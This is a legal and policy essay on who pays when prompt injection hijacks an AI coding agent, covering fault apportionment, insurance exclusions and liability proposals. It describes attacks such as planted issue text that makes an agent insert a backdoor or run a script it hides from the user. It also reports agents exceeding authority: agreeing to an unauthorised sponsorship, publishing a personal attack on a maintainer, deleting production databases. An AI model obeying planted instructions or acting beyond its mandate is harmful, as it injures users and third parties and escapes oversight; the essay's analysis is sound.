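How much each party ends up paying depends on the liability rule as well as the percentages. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage, so the victim bears the share of anyone who is missing or bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole recoverable loss from any one of the liable parties. A party that pays more than its share can seek contribution from the others, but it bears the risk that they cannot pay.

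Many states mix the two rules, for example by making only the defendants with the largest shares jointly liable. Sixteen had adopted pure several liability by 2002, according to a law professors' brief cited in *The End Game of Tort Reform* (Bublick, 2003). English and German courts generally let a victim collect the full loss from any one wrongdoer. The EU's product liability directive does the same for private individuals, so the dispute over the attacker's share is mostly American.

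Juries have little to guide them in choosing the percentages. The Restatement says they should consider how blameworthy each party's conduct was and how strongly it contributed to the harm, but it also says that nobody can precisely compare deliberate and careless conduct. Mukherjee and Chang propose drawing a graph of the human decisions and AI actions that led to the harm, and treating an AI system's safety features as evidence of the care its makers took. The graph could help a jury see why a vendor deserves a larger share than a deployer, but the jury would still have to choose the percentages.

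### Whether the attacker gets a share

American courts traditionally did not compare deliberate wrongs with careless ones, so a careless defendant could not reduce what it owed by blaming a criminal. That changed after many states limited joint liability in the 1980s. A defendant that pays only its own share of the damages owes less for every percentage point of fault the jury assigns to someone else, even someone who will never pay. Bublick found that, of the 22 states whose courts had recently considered the question by 2003, 14 allowed the comparison in at least some cases and eight refused it. Most other states had kept the old rule, often without re-examining it.

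The law can also change quickly. In 1998, Connecticut's Supreme Court allowed the comparison in a case about a petrol station attendant killed by a robber, but the state legislature reversed the decision nine months later.

The main argument against giving the attacker a share is that it can cancel the duty to take precautions. In a 1984 Kansas case, a truck stop repairing a truck's tyre left the truck unlocked with the keys in the ignition, and a thief stole and wrecked it. The jury assigned 50% of the fault to the thief, 40% to the truck's owners and 10% to the truck stop. The state's Supreme Court rejected this division because theft was exactly what the truck stop was supposed to guard against.

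Courts on the other side argue that no defendant should pay more than its fair share, and that juries can compare different kinds of wrong. Bublick replies that the percentages do not measure how much of the harm each party caused. This is a good reply in a hijacking case, where the harm might not have happened without the vendor's weak filter or without the deployer's careless merge. But a company that made one mistake can reasonably object to paying for a crime it did not plan, especially if the loss is enormous.

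The Indiana case *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (FindLaw) shows how much can depend on the rule for dividing the loss. Its facts resemble a failure to revoke a publishing token. A motel owner hired a maintenance man without checking his criminal record and gave him a master keycard. The man left after two days, and the owner neither took the card back nor deactivated it. Within weeks the man robbed and murdered a guest, though nobody proved that he had used the card.

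The jury put the damages at $2.07 million and assigned 97% of the fault to the killer, 2% to the motel owner and 1% to the guest. The guest's estate was therefore entitled to only $41,400 from the owner. The estate asked the courts to apply section 14 of the apportionment volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. Section 14 covers a party that is liable because it failed to guard the victim against the kind of intentional wrong that occurred. Such a party is jointly and severally liable for the intentional wrongdoer's share as well as its own. Under that rule, the motel owner would have owed 99% of the damages, or $2,049,300.

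Indiana's Supreme Court refused to adopt section 14 in 2013, although an intermediate appeal court had adopted it. The state's statute requires juries to count intentional wrongs, and it had replaced joint liability and ruled out contribution. The court did uphold an order for a new trial on the percentages, which the trial judge had found unsupported by the evidence. It added that a jury may assign more fault to a careless owner than to the criminal. So even in a state that rejects section 14, a victim can try to persuade the jury that an attack was possible only because the deployer was careless.

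Section 14 would not cover every careless party in a hijacking. Filtering hidden text and restricting who can start an agent are precautions against attackers, so a vendor or deployer that neglected them fits the rule well. Code review is meant to catch honest mistakes as well as attacks, so a firm whose only failing was a hasty merge could argue that its lapse was not specifically a failure to guard against attackers.

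The Restatement's apportionment rules cover death, injury and physical damage to tangible property, and Bublick notes that they leave out claims for purely economic loss. A business whose only losses were the costs of investigating an attack and replacing its passwords would therefore have to persuade a court to extend section 14 to its claim.

### The $10 million example

Suppose a software firm lets a coding agent work on issues that strangers post in its public repository. An attacker posts an issue that hijacks the agent, which adds a backdoor to the firm's product, and an employee merges the change. The attacker then uses the backdoor to corrupt the firmware on customers' machines so badly that the machines have to be replaced. Replacing them, together with the business lost in the meantime, costs the customers $10 million.

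The percentages below are assumptions, not estimates of what a jury would decide.

| Party | Assumed share of fault | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 70% | Planted the instructions and used the backdoor |
| Deployer (the firm) | 15% | Let strangers' text direct the agent, and merged the change |
| Agent vendor | 10% | Left a known gap in its filter |
| Customers | 5% | Ignored a warning to remove the infected release |

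The employee has no separate share because the firm is liable for its employees' carelessness at work. The example also assumes that nobody can find the attacker, that the model developer was not at fault, that the customers' contracts with the firm do not limit their claims, and that a court treats the ruined machines as damaged property.

Under several liability, the deployer pays $1.5 million and the vendor $1 million. The customers collect $2.5 million and bear the other $7.5 million, which is the attacker's $7 million share plus their own $500,000.

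Under section 14, the deployer and the vendor must also cover the attacker's $7 million, so the customers can collect $9.5 million. They may have to collect it from both companies, because the deployer owes $8.5 million (its own 15% plus the attacker's 70%) and the vendor owes at most $8 million. The two companies then divide the $9.5 million in the ratio of their own faults, 15 to 10, so the deployer pays $5.7 million and the vendor $3.8 million.

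The vendor's contract can change this division. Suppose it caps what the vendor owes the deployer, including contribution, at $100,000. In a state with full joint and several liability, the customers could collect all $9.5 million from the deployer, which would recover $100,000 from the vendor and bear $9.4 million. If only section 14 applied, the deployer would pay the customers no more than $8.5 million and bear $8.4 million.

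The cap does not bind the customers, so the deployer would do much better if the customers also sued the vendor. If they collected $3.8 million from the vendor, the deployer would pay only its own $5.7 million and would not need contribution. However, if the deployer had promised to indemnify the vendor against such claims, it might have to repay that $3.8 million and would then bear the whole $9.5 million.

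### Changing the loss and the deployer

Now suppose the attacker copies data instead of ruining machines, and the same $10 million loss consists of investigation costs and lost business. If the economic loss rule bars the customers' negligence claims, they collect nothing in negligence from the deployer or the vendor, however fault is divided. They may still have a contract claim against the deployer. If their contracts cap the deployer's liability at a year's fees, and the affected customers paid $400,000 that year (another assumption), they recover at most 4% of their loss.

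Now suppose the machines are ruined as before, but the deployer is an unpaid maintainer who gives the software away. The maintainer's share stays at 15%, although a jury might well choose less. If the open source licence validly excludes liability, the maintainer pays nothing. Under several liability, the users collect only the vendor's $1 million. Under section 14, the vendor owes its own 10% and the attacker's 70%, or $8 million. It generally could not claim contribution from the maintainer, because contribution requires both parties to be liable to the victim.

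If the licence's exclusion failed, the maintainer would owe $1.5 million under several liability and up to $8.5 million under section 14. A maintainer with $50,000 in savings could not pay either amount. The users would get little more than before, and the maintainer could be ruined.

| Case | Victims collect | Deployer or maintainer bears | Vendor bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | $1 million |
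| Section 14 | $9.5 million | $5.7 million | $3.8 million |
| Full joint liability, with the deployer paying everything and contribution capped | $9.5 million | $9.4 million | $100,000 |
| Economic loss rule bars negligence claims | Nothing in negligence | Nothing in negligence | Nothing in negligence |
| Unpaid maintainer with a valid licence, several liability | $1 million | Nothing | $1 million |
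| Unpaid maintainer with a valid licence, section 14 | $8 million | Nothing | $8 million |

The assumption about the type of loss affects the result most. Reclassifying the loss as purely financial can reduce the customers' negligence claim from $9.5 million to nothing. The next most important assumption is whether the companies must cover the attacker's share, which is worth $7 million to the customers. The cap on contribution costs the customers nothing in this example, but it can cost the deployer $3.7 million.

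The attacker's exact percentage greatly affects how much the customers collect under several liability but has little effect under section 14. If the jury assigned 93% to the attacker and only 2% to the deployer and vendor together, the customers would collect $200,000 under several liability. They would still collect $9.5 million under section 14, because their own share would still be 5%. A victim's lawyer should therefore look for evidence of damaged property and check the state's rule on the attacker's share before spending much effort on whether the vendor deserves 10% or 15%.

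### What ordinary insurance covers

These sums are worth little to the customers if the deployer cannot pay. A small firm that owes $5.7 million will probably need insurance to pay it, and no general law requires the firm to have any. Finding the attacker would not help much, because most liability policies do not cover harm that the insured causes deliberately.

Three kinds of insurance are most relevant. General liability insurance covers claims for injury and property damage. Professional liability insurance, which software companies usually buy as technology errors and omissions cover, covers claims that a product or service failed. Cyber insurance covers a company's own costs after a security breach, such as investigation and lost business, and often claims by outsiders.

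A single AI failure can fall under several of these policies or none. Jones Day (2026) gives the example of a failed logistics platform, which either cyber or property insurance might cover. A September report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM lists four scenarios, one of which is defective AI output that harms outsiders. Hinton (2026) points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that the report does not identify which policy would pay in each scenario.

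Until recently most policies did not mention AI, so insurers paid for AI losses under their ordinary wording. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" cover to the cover for hacking that insurers found themselves providing twenty years ago, before they wrote exclusions and sold separate cyber policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that more insurers have been asking state regulators for permission to use them.

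One of these forms, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines to include systems that create code. A companion form does the same for general liability policies. The customers in the example need to prove property damage to get past the economic loss rule, but the exclusion removes that damage from the deployer's policy, so the stronger their case, the more likely the deployer is to face it without this insurance.

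Lyons expects disputes over the words "arising out of". An insurer would argue that the loss arose out of AI because an agent wrote the backdoor. The deployer could answer that the loss arose out of a crime. Courts often read this phrase to require only a loose causal connection, but they also tend to interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer. The insurer's argument is stronger here than in a case like Cline's, where an intruder wrote the malicious code and an AI bot had probably only helped expose the token.

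Some exclusions in professional liability policies are broader. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reports that the insurer Berkley wrote one for "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Under this wording, the insurer would only have to show that the claim arose from the use of AI, not that the agent's code was defective.

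Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote another version of the exclusion that applies only to the use of generative AI "by the insured". A company that resold the infected product without using AI itself would keep its cover under that wording. The Insurance Services Office's form has no such limit, so the reseller could lose cover because of an agent it didn't know about. Many businesses may not know which wording they have. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, warns insurance brokers that most of their clients have not checked.

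### Why cyber insurance may still fall short

Cyber insurers have mostly done the opposite. Many now state explicitly that a security failure caused by AI is still a security failure, according to Salangsang's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) also found that insurers were mainly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI, not adding exclusions.

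These policies fit a hijacking better than an accident because a hijacking involves an attacker. In April 2026 a coding agent used an access token with too many permissions to delete the production databases and backups of a company called PocketOS. Nobody had attacked the company, so a policy that requires an intruder might not have paid.

Even in a hijacking, an insurer could dispute whether anyone gained unauthorised access to the deployer's systems, much as a defendant could under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The attacker's later intrusion was plainly unauthorised, but it was on the customers' machines. A deployer would be safer with a policy that also covers claims for passing malicious code to others.

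Insurance can cover much less than its total limit. Salangsang describes cyber insurance with a total limit of $5 million but a limit of only $500,000 for AI claims. With the full $5 million available, the deployer in the example would have to pay $700,000 of its $5.7 million bill itself. With the lower limit, it would have to pay $5.2 million.

Some insurers also exclude events in which one AI failure affects many companies at once. An Aon executive quoted by Salangsang said the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 claims caused by an error at one AI provider. This limit is sensible because insurers rely on their customers not all suffering losses together. But the exclusion could leave victims without cover when a backdoor enters a popular package, or when attackers exploit the same weakness in thousands of copies of an agent.

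The customers might have their own cyber insurance, which could pay for some of their lost business before anyone decides who was at fault. Their insurers would then usually take over their claims against the deployer and the vendor, up to the amount they had paid. Several liability would then leave the attacker's share partly with the customers' insurers, while section 14 would move that share to the deployer, the vendor and their insurers.

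### Policies written for AI agents

Insurers have started selling policies specifically for AI, but many cover other risks and would not normally pay for losses from a backdoor. Claims Journal reports that Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL insure against problems such as poor model performance, false outputs and infringement of intellectual property. McGee (2026) reports in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* that the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy in September 2026.

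AIUC-1, a security standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a closer fit. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lovable became the first coding agent platform certified under it in August 2026. The standard's 51 requirements cover areas such as password and token handling, isolated execution and human oversight, and outside testers attack the agent every quarter. Insurance through Lloyd's of London covers Lovable's customers against the failures the standard is meant to prevent.

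Stan argues that this holds companies to account better than a voluntary code, because someone loses money if the safeguards fail. That is an advantage, and the requirements on tokens and isolation address weaknesses like those at Cline. But the company that certifies the agents earns money by doing so, and insurers have little claims history to use in setting prices. The insurance protects people who use the agent, so it would benefit a downstream user only if it also covered claims against those people.

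Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor all of a company's AI agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. It has raised $10 million, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Paying the $9.5 million owed in the example would use nearly all of that money unless other insurers shared the risk.

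## Proposals for rules made for AI agents

Under existing law, victims of a hijacking may have to bear most of the loss themselves, and researchers and politicians have proposed rules specifically for AI agents. These proposals can build on existing law, which already attributes much of what a program does to its user.

### How the law treats a program's acts now

American contract law has covered automated transactions since the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 49 states have adopted. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no human knew about it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also requires that the program's action be "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

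That condition would be hard to apply to a hijacked agent that orders a paid service. The official comments on the 1999 Act call the program a tool of the person who uses it, but the user could answer that the hijacker was using it. In any case, these rules only concern contracts, so they do not require anyone to compensate a third party whose computer was damaged through a backdoor.

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) summarises the law on people who act for others. According to its comments, computer programs cannot be agents in the legal sense and are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Treating a program as a tool can be lenient towards its deployer, because the owner of a tool is normally liable only for their own carelessness. If a thief drives a stolen van into a shop window, the van's owner does not have to pay for the damage just because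 they own the van.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision on a company's responsibility for what its AI system tells a customer. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812 because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and nobody had tampered with the chatbot. The decision counts against a deployer who blames only the agent, but it bases liability on the deployer's carelessness.

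Courts may soon have to go further. In September, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI was being sued over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI was still an open legal question.

### Treating the agent like an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If this rule covered AI agents, a deployer would have to pay for harm its agent caused whenever a human employee would have been liable for doing the same thing.

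A court or legislature would have to adopt this comparison deliberately, because an AI system has no legal duties to break. An article in Tech Policy Press makes a similar point about corporate crime, where a company's guilt usually depends on a human with a guilty mind: "An AI is not an employee, much less a senior manager."

An employer is liable only for acts within the scope of the employment, so a deployer might argue that a hijacked agent was working for the attacker. The strength of that argument depends on whether the agent is more like a disloyal employee or a deceived one. In *Morrisons v Various Claimants* (2020), an employee published the payroll data of about 100,000 colleagues. Britain's Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable, because the employee was pursuing a personal vendetta. By contrast, a clerk who is deceived into paying a forged invoice is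 still doing the employer's work.

A hijacked agent usually resembles the clerk. In the Trail of Bits demonstration, the planted text described the attacker's script as a security measure, and the agent ran it while working on the translations its user wanted, with no private purpose. An act done unknowingly for an attacker would therefore normally fall within the "employment". The case would be harder if the planted text were unrelated to the task, like the prompt in Amazon Q that called for wiping the user's files.

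If the agent were held to the standard of a careful employee, the deployer would not be liable for a mistake that such an employee could also have made. This standard helps the victim, since hidden text that fools a model would often look absurd to a programmer. For example, a programmer would be careless to obey an order in a bug report to run an unknown script and never mention it. The victim also needs less evidence than in an ordinary negligence claim, because they have to prove what the agent did and who was running it, but not which of the deployer's safeguards failed.

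*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Yao compares a user who sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent with a client who hires an independent contractor. Clients are generally not liable for a contractor's methods. Yao compares an agent that abandons the user's goal altogether with an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for a major departure from the employee's duties, which ends the employer's liability. In both situations, Yao shifts responsibility towards whoever built the agent or gave it such unrestricted tools.

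The contractor comparison is limited because a human contractor can be sued and may be insured, while an AI agent has no money. A rule that excuses the client therefore works only if the vendor has to pay instead. The frolic comparison also fits a hijacking poorly, because an employee chooses to go on a frolic.

Yao's approach addresses an unfairness in vicarious liability. An employer can train its staff, but a deployer cannot retrain the model or repair the vendor's filter. Supporters of vicarious liability can reply that the deployer profits from the agent, decides what it can access and can recover money from the vendor. This reply is fair for a large company that can negotiate its contracts, but unconvincing for a volunteer who earns nothing from the project and has accepted the vendor's liability cap.

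One possible compromise draws on an older form of vicarious liability. Mukherjee and Chang describe how Roman law dealt with business conducted by enslaved people, whom creditors could not sue. The slaveholder was fully liable for transactions they had ordered, but their liability for others could be limited to the value of a fund they had given the enslaved person to manage. A modern rule could similarly make deployers fully liable for what they told an agent to do, and liable up to a fixed sum for anything else. That would protect volunteers from financial ruin, though a low limit would leave most of a large loss unpaid.

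### The Reasonable Agent standard

Yao also proposes a standard of care for the companies that build agents. A "Reasonable Agent" has four features:

- It describes any high-risk action and gets the user's approval before taking it.
- It shows how certain it is and where its information came from.
- It regularly checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- It keeps a log that nobody can secretly alter.

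A court would judge the design of these features rather than the quality of the model's answers, which Yao thinks judges and juries are poorly equipped to assess.

The court would ask four questions about the harmful step to decide which legal rule applies. None of Yao's own cases involves a hijacking, but a court could ask the same questions about the Trail of Bits attack.

| Question for the log | Answer in the Trail of Bits attack |
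|---|---|
| Did a person set an overall goal? | Yes, to add Spanish and French |
| Do the agent's stated steps connect that goal to the harmful one? | Arguably, because the planted text made the script look like part of the job |
| Was the step within the agent's permissions? | Yes |
| Did it cross a high-risk boundary without approval? | Probably, because the agent ran an unknown script, though the altered file still needed a merge |

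Yao applies the contractor comparison if the steps are connected and treats the agent as having been on a frolic if they are not. A hijacking is near the border between the two, but the agent vendor is the most likely to pay in either case.

Yao first illustrates the purpose of the approval requirement with a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Heyneman eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. He had authorised the agent to seek access but not to commit him to the sponsorship, so Yao would examine whether the product gave him a real chance to refuse it.

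Another example is a coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer in February 2026, after the maintainer rejected its contribution. Its operator had let it find bugs, propose changes and write blog posts, and had not reviewed the attack before publication. Yao judges each stage separately, from the operator's initial decision to give the agent this freedom to the writing and publication of the post. This would also work for a hijacking, where assigning the issue, running the script and merging the code involve different people's decisions.

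Under Yao's standard, a user who makes an informed and specific choice to switch off approvals bears more of the fault, but that choice does not excuse the vendor for everything that follows. Cursor's contract, by contrast, leaves "all risks" of unconfirmed code with the user.

A hijacked agent can defeat an approval step by misdescribing its action. The Trail of Bits attackers told the agent never to mention the script, so a summary written by the model might have left it out. The vendor can largely solve this by having the harness show the user the actual command. Yao points out that Claude Code and Codex already require approval for some technical operations, but asks whether they do so at the points that matter legally, such as before an action that could harm outsiders. Users may still approve requests out of habit, and Yao accepts that the standard needs testing with real users.

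Another problem is that the company holding the log is often the one facing the claim. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging if records are missing or selective. That could be harsh on a deployer whose agent deleted its transcripts after 30 days by default. It would be fairer to count the missing log against the vendor that chose the default, unless the deployer already knew something had gone wrong.

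An agent could have all four features and still be easy to hijack with planted instructions, so a court would also need to consider the vendor's filters and testing.

### Operational Agency

Many legal claims depend on what someone intended or foresaw, but the law does not recognise an AI system as having intentions. Mukherjee and Chang propose a framework called Operational Agency, in which a court would use the system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. The goals the system pursues stand in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. The system would still have no legal duties.

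The court would then add this evidence to the graph that Mukherjee and Chang propose for dividing fault. In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful, and the chain of agents makes it hard to see whose decision led to the copying. A graph could help a court trace the copying back to decisions by the user, the deployer or the developer.

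This approach divides the blame after a hijacking among those whose decisions contributed, and existing rules then determine what each owes. It needs more evidence than vicarious liability does, because the claimant would want the vendor's design records and test results as well as the session log.

The first measure is hard to apply to a hijacked agent because the agent's goal comes from the attacker. If a court treated that goal as evidence of the deployer's intent, it would blame a victim of the attack for the attacker's plan. Mukherjee and Chang's graph can show that the goal entered through the planted text, so the court could assign the intent to the attacker and judge the vendor and deployer mainly by their safeguards.

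The measure of foresight could also help a claimant. If the same model identified the script as dangerous when asked about it directly, the claimant could argue that the vendor should have built in that check. This would prove only that a precaution was possible, so the claimant would still have to show that it was reasonable and would have stopped the attack.

### Certified delegation

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) starts from a different dispute, over whether people may let an agent operate their online accounts when the platform objects. In its economic model, a user, an agent provider and a platform all invest before they bargain over the gains.

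If the platform can ban any agent, it can wait until the user and the provider have invested and then demand a larger share of the gains. The user and the provider expect this, so they invest too little. But if users can delegate to any agent, the provider has too little reason to prevent harm to other people. Zhang and Xu propose certification as a compromise. A platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent's expected risk was below a set threshold, but it could exclude a riskier one.

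The user would have to authorise the agent explicitly and be able to withdraw that permission. The provider would have to keep logs, limit the data the agent collects and have procedures for security problems, including prompt injection. Zhang and Xu also divide responsibility among four parties, and the table applies that division to a coding agent working through a GitHub account.

| Party | What it would answer for | Effect after a hijacking |
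|---|---|---|
| Agent provider (the vendor) | Unsafe automation under its control, actions outside the agent's authority and missing logs | Usually the main party to pay |
| Platform | Careless login or interface security | Possibly liable if its page hid text that the agent received |
| Account holder (often the deployer) | Deliberate misuse, or knowingly overriding required warnings | Liable for switching off a required confirmation, but not for overlooking a lock file |
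| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt review, or failing to update its standards after learning of a risk | Possibly liable if it had ignored a well-known attack |

Zhang and Xu say that their model does not produce a unique liability rule. They base the division on the principle that responsibility should fall on whoever can best prevent, monitor or control the risk. The list does not fully follow this principle because it omits careless but honest account holders. A deployer that gives an agent far more access than it needs can prevent a great deal of harm, but it would be liable only if it had knowingly overridden a warning.

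Certification may also give false confidence, because attack methods change quickly and an agent that was safe in March might be easy to hijack in September. Zhang and Xu therefore want standards to change when serious new vulnerabilities are found, and would let platforms suspend a certified agent for a limited time in an emergency.

A platform that certifies agents knows its own systems best, but it may have a conflict of interest. GitHub, for example, sells Copilot and hosts rival agents, so it could use safety as an excuse to exclude competitors. In such cases, Zhang and Xu see more merit in independent auditors under public oversight. They also suggest that providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond before certification. This could matter more to victims than the certificate itself, provided that downstream users who had no account with the provider could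 claim the money.

### Strict liability, compulsory insurance and funds

A simpler proposal is to make AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause even if they were careful. American law already does this for activities such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains however much care people take. Porcaro (2026), a law professor at Duke, argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI poses a similar risk to digital infrastructure. He suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable.

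Such a rule would greatly help the customers in the $10 million example. They would have to prove that the agent added the backdoor and that the backdoor ruined their machines, but not that anyone was careless. If their own 5% share of the fault still reduced their award, they could collect $9.5 million from either company, assuming the vendor also hosted the model.

Other versions place liability on the model developer. In a proposal described by Tech Policy Press, Gabriel Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to keeping wild animals. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill in July that would cover only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The harm would have to include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.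 The $10 million example is only 1% of the property threshold, so most hijackings would fall outside the bill.

Strict liability makes a company consider whether a feature is worth offering at all, an advantage the economist Steven Shavell set out in 1980. A company liable only for negligence pays nothing once it has taken reasonable care, so it has little reason to consider the remaining risk, whereas a strictly liable company also pays for the harm that reasonable care doesn't prevent. A strictly liable vendor might then decide not to let strangers' bug reports start an agent, even if its filter was as good as any other vendor's. Porcaro adds that judges and juries would not have to study the latest research to decide what reasonable care was.

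American courts are unlikely to take this step on their own for coding agents. Porcaro acknowledges that the rule for very dangerous activities has traditionally concerned physical harm, not stolen data or lost money. The Restatement (Third) of Torts also excludes activities "of common usage" from that rule, and many programmers now use coding agents every day. A legislature could set aside both limits.

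Other objections concern the rule's effects. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it might not work, could curtail open source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The danger to open source is real because people who give models away, like volunteer maintainers, cannot charge for the risk. A law could avoid much of this harm by applying only to commercial vendors and deployers. It is harder to keep AI companies out of their customers' businesses, because a company that must pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to do the work itself and control the permissions.

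Making only the vendor liable could also make deployers careless. Joint liability reduces this problem if the companies can later divide the cost according to fault, but a liability cap in the vendor's contract could undo that division.

Strict liability does little for victims if the liable company has no money, so some proposals add compulsory insurance or a compensation fund. Yao observes that insurance settles who pays without establishing who was responsible, and that it can weaken the incentive to be careful. Insurers could counter the weaker incentive by charging less for agents with good logs and approval steps.

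British road traffic law shows how a fund could compensate victims when the attacker can't be found. Drivers must have insurance, and the Motor Insurers' Bureau uses a levy on insurers to compensate people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A hijacker who disappears is much like a hit-and-run driver. If five million users of coding agents each paid $2 a year, the $10 million raised would cover one loss as large as the one in the example. A backdoor in a very popular package could cost far more, so the fund would need a limit on payments or a government guarantee.

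### A safe harbour for approved practices

The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 proposed making companies liable for insecure software. It proposed a law to stop powerful software makers from excluding all liability by contract. Companies that developed and maintained their software securely would be protected from liability under a safe harbour. The approved practices would draw on sources such as the Secure Software Development Framework from the standards agency NIST. The strategy also proposed that open source developers should not be held responsible when their components are used in commercial products.

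After a hijacking, an agent vendor would have to pay damages if it had ignored the approved practices and this had caused the harm. The main evidence would be its development records and security audits. If the vendor had followed the practices, the victims would have to seek compensation from someone else. Vendors would know in advance what they had to do, which they rarely do under negligence law.

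Congress has not enacted the proposal, and federal policy has since moved away from it. In June 2025, President Trump ordered an end to a plan to make government suppliers submit proof of secure development to a central agency. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement for agencies to collect statements about secure development, though agencies may still ask for them.

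Some states have narrower safe harbours for data breaches. Ohio's, adopted in 2018, gives a company a defence to certain negligence claims if it follows a recognised security framework. This encourages companies to improve their security but, unlike the 2023 proposal, does not create a new claim for victims.

A list of approved practices can quickly become outdated, and following it can turn into paperwork, as with other compliance duties. Legislators could reduce this danger by keeping the usual American rule that compliance is evidence of care but not a complete defence, so that a victim could still prove that the vendor had ignored a known attack. This rule would be less predictable for vendors than an absolute safe harbour, but a safe harbour would bar the victim's claim even when the official list was out of date.

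### The political argument

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who had to prove fault. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output, unless the defendant proved otherwise.

The proposal's effect on hijackings would have been limited. Most coding agents are not high-risk systems, so the disclosure rule would not have applied to them. The presumption could have covered systems that are not high-risk, but only if the court thought causation was excessively difficult to prove, and the victim would still have had to prove fault. Unlike the new Product Liability Directive, the proposal also covered claims by businesses. It could have helped the design firm whose servers were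 stopped for three days, though only in countries that compensate financial loss caused by carelessness.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. According to Stanciuc, this was part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the European Parliament on 22 October 2026 that the Commission had supported the directive, but that there was "big reluctance" among national governments and no agreement in sight. The two explanations are compatible, since the lack of agreement would have made the proposal easier to drop.

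In that debate, Socialists and Greens asked for new liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a law that also covers the development and testing of AI, which would include incidents like the intrusion into Hugging Face.

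Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that supporters of more regulation were living on a "different planet" while European developers fell behind American and Chinese ones. She argued that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. Síkela also pointed to the revised Product Liability Directive. But the disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed international inspections of AI together with liability requirements. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), also named Voss among the members who have spoken about gaps in the law.

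Kokalari's argument is weak on compensation. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, points out that fines under the Act can punish a company without paying its victims. A phone charger that burned someone's house would be a typical case for the Product Liability Directive, but businesses that lose money to a backdoor cannot claim under it, so the comparison doesn't fit them. Reviving the 2022 proposal would make it easier to connect fault to the harm, but would not give businesses a right to compensation for financial loss where national law denies it.

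Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also suggested a liability framework, according to a Politico report that Stanciuc describes. Altman raised it after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. That condition makes sense for an agent that attacks outsiders without being asked, but it is a poor test for hijacked coding agents because changing an address in a lock file takes no hacking skill. A weaker model could do the same damage and might be easier to hijack.

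In a podcast interview, Altman also said that people should "accept bounded risks" in exchange for AI's benefits, but not catastrophic ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*). Even if he is right, it does not follow that the victims of bounded risks should bear the losses, since a society can accept road accidents and still require drivers to have insurance.

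OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, including common testing and stronger cybersecurity. But earlier in 2026 it supported a bill that would have reduced developers' potential liability, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. The two positions are compatible, but limiting liability would leave victims bearing more of the cost of an accident.

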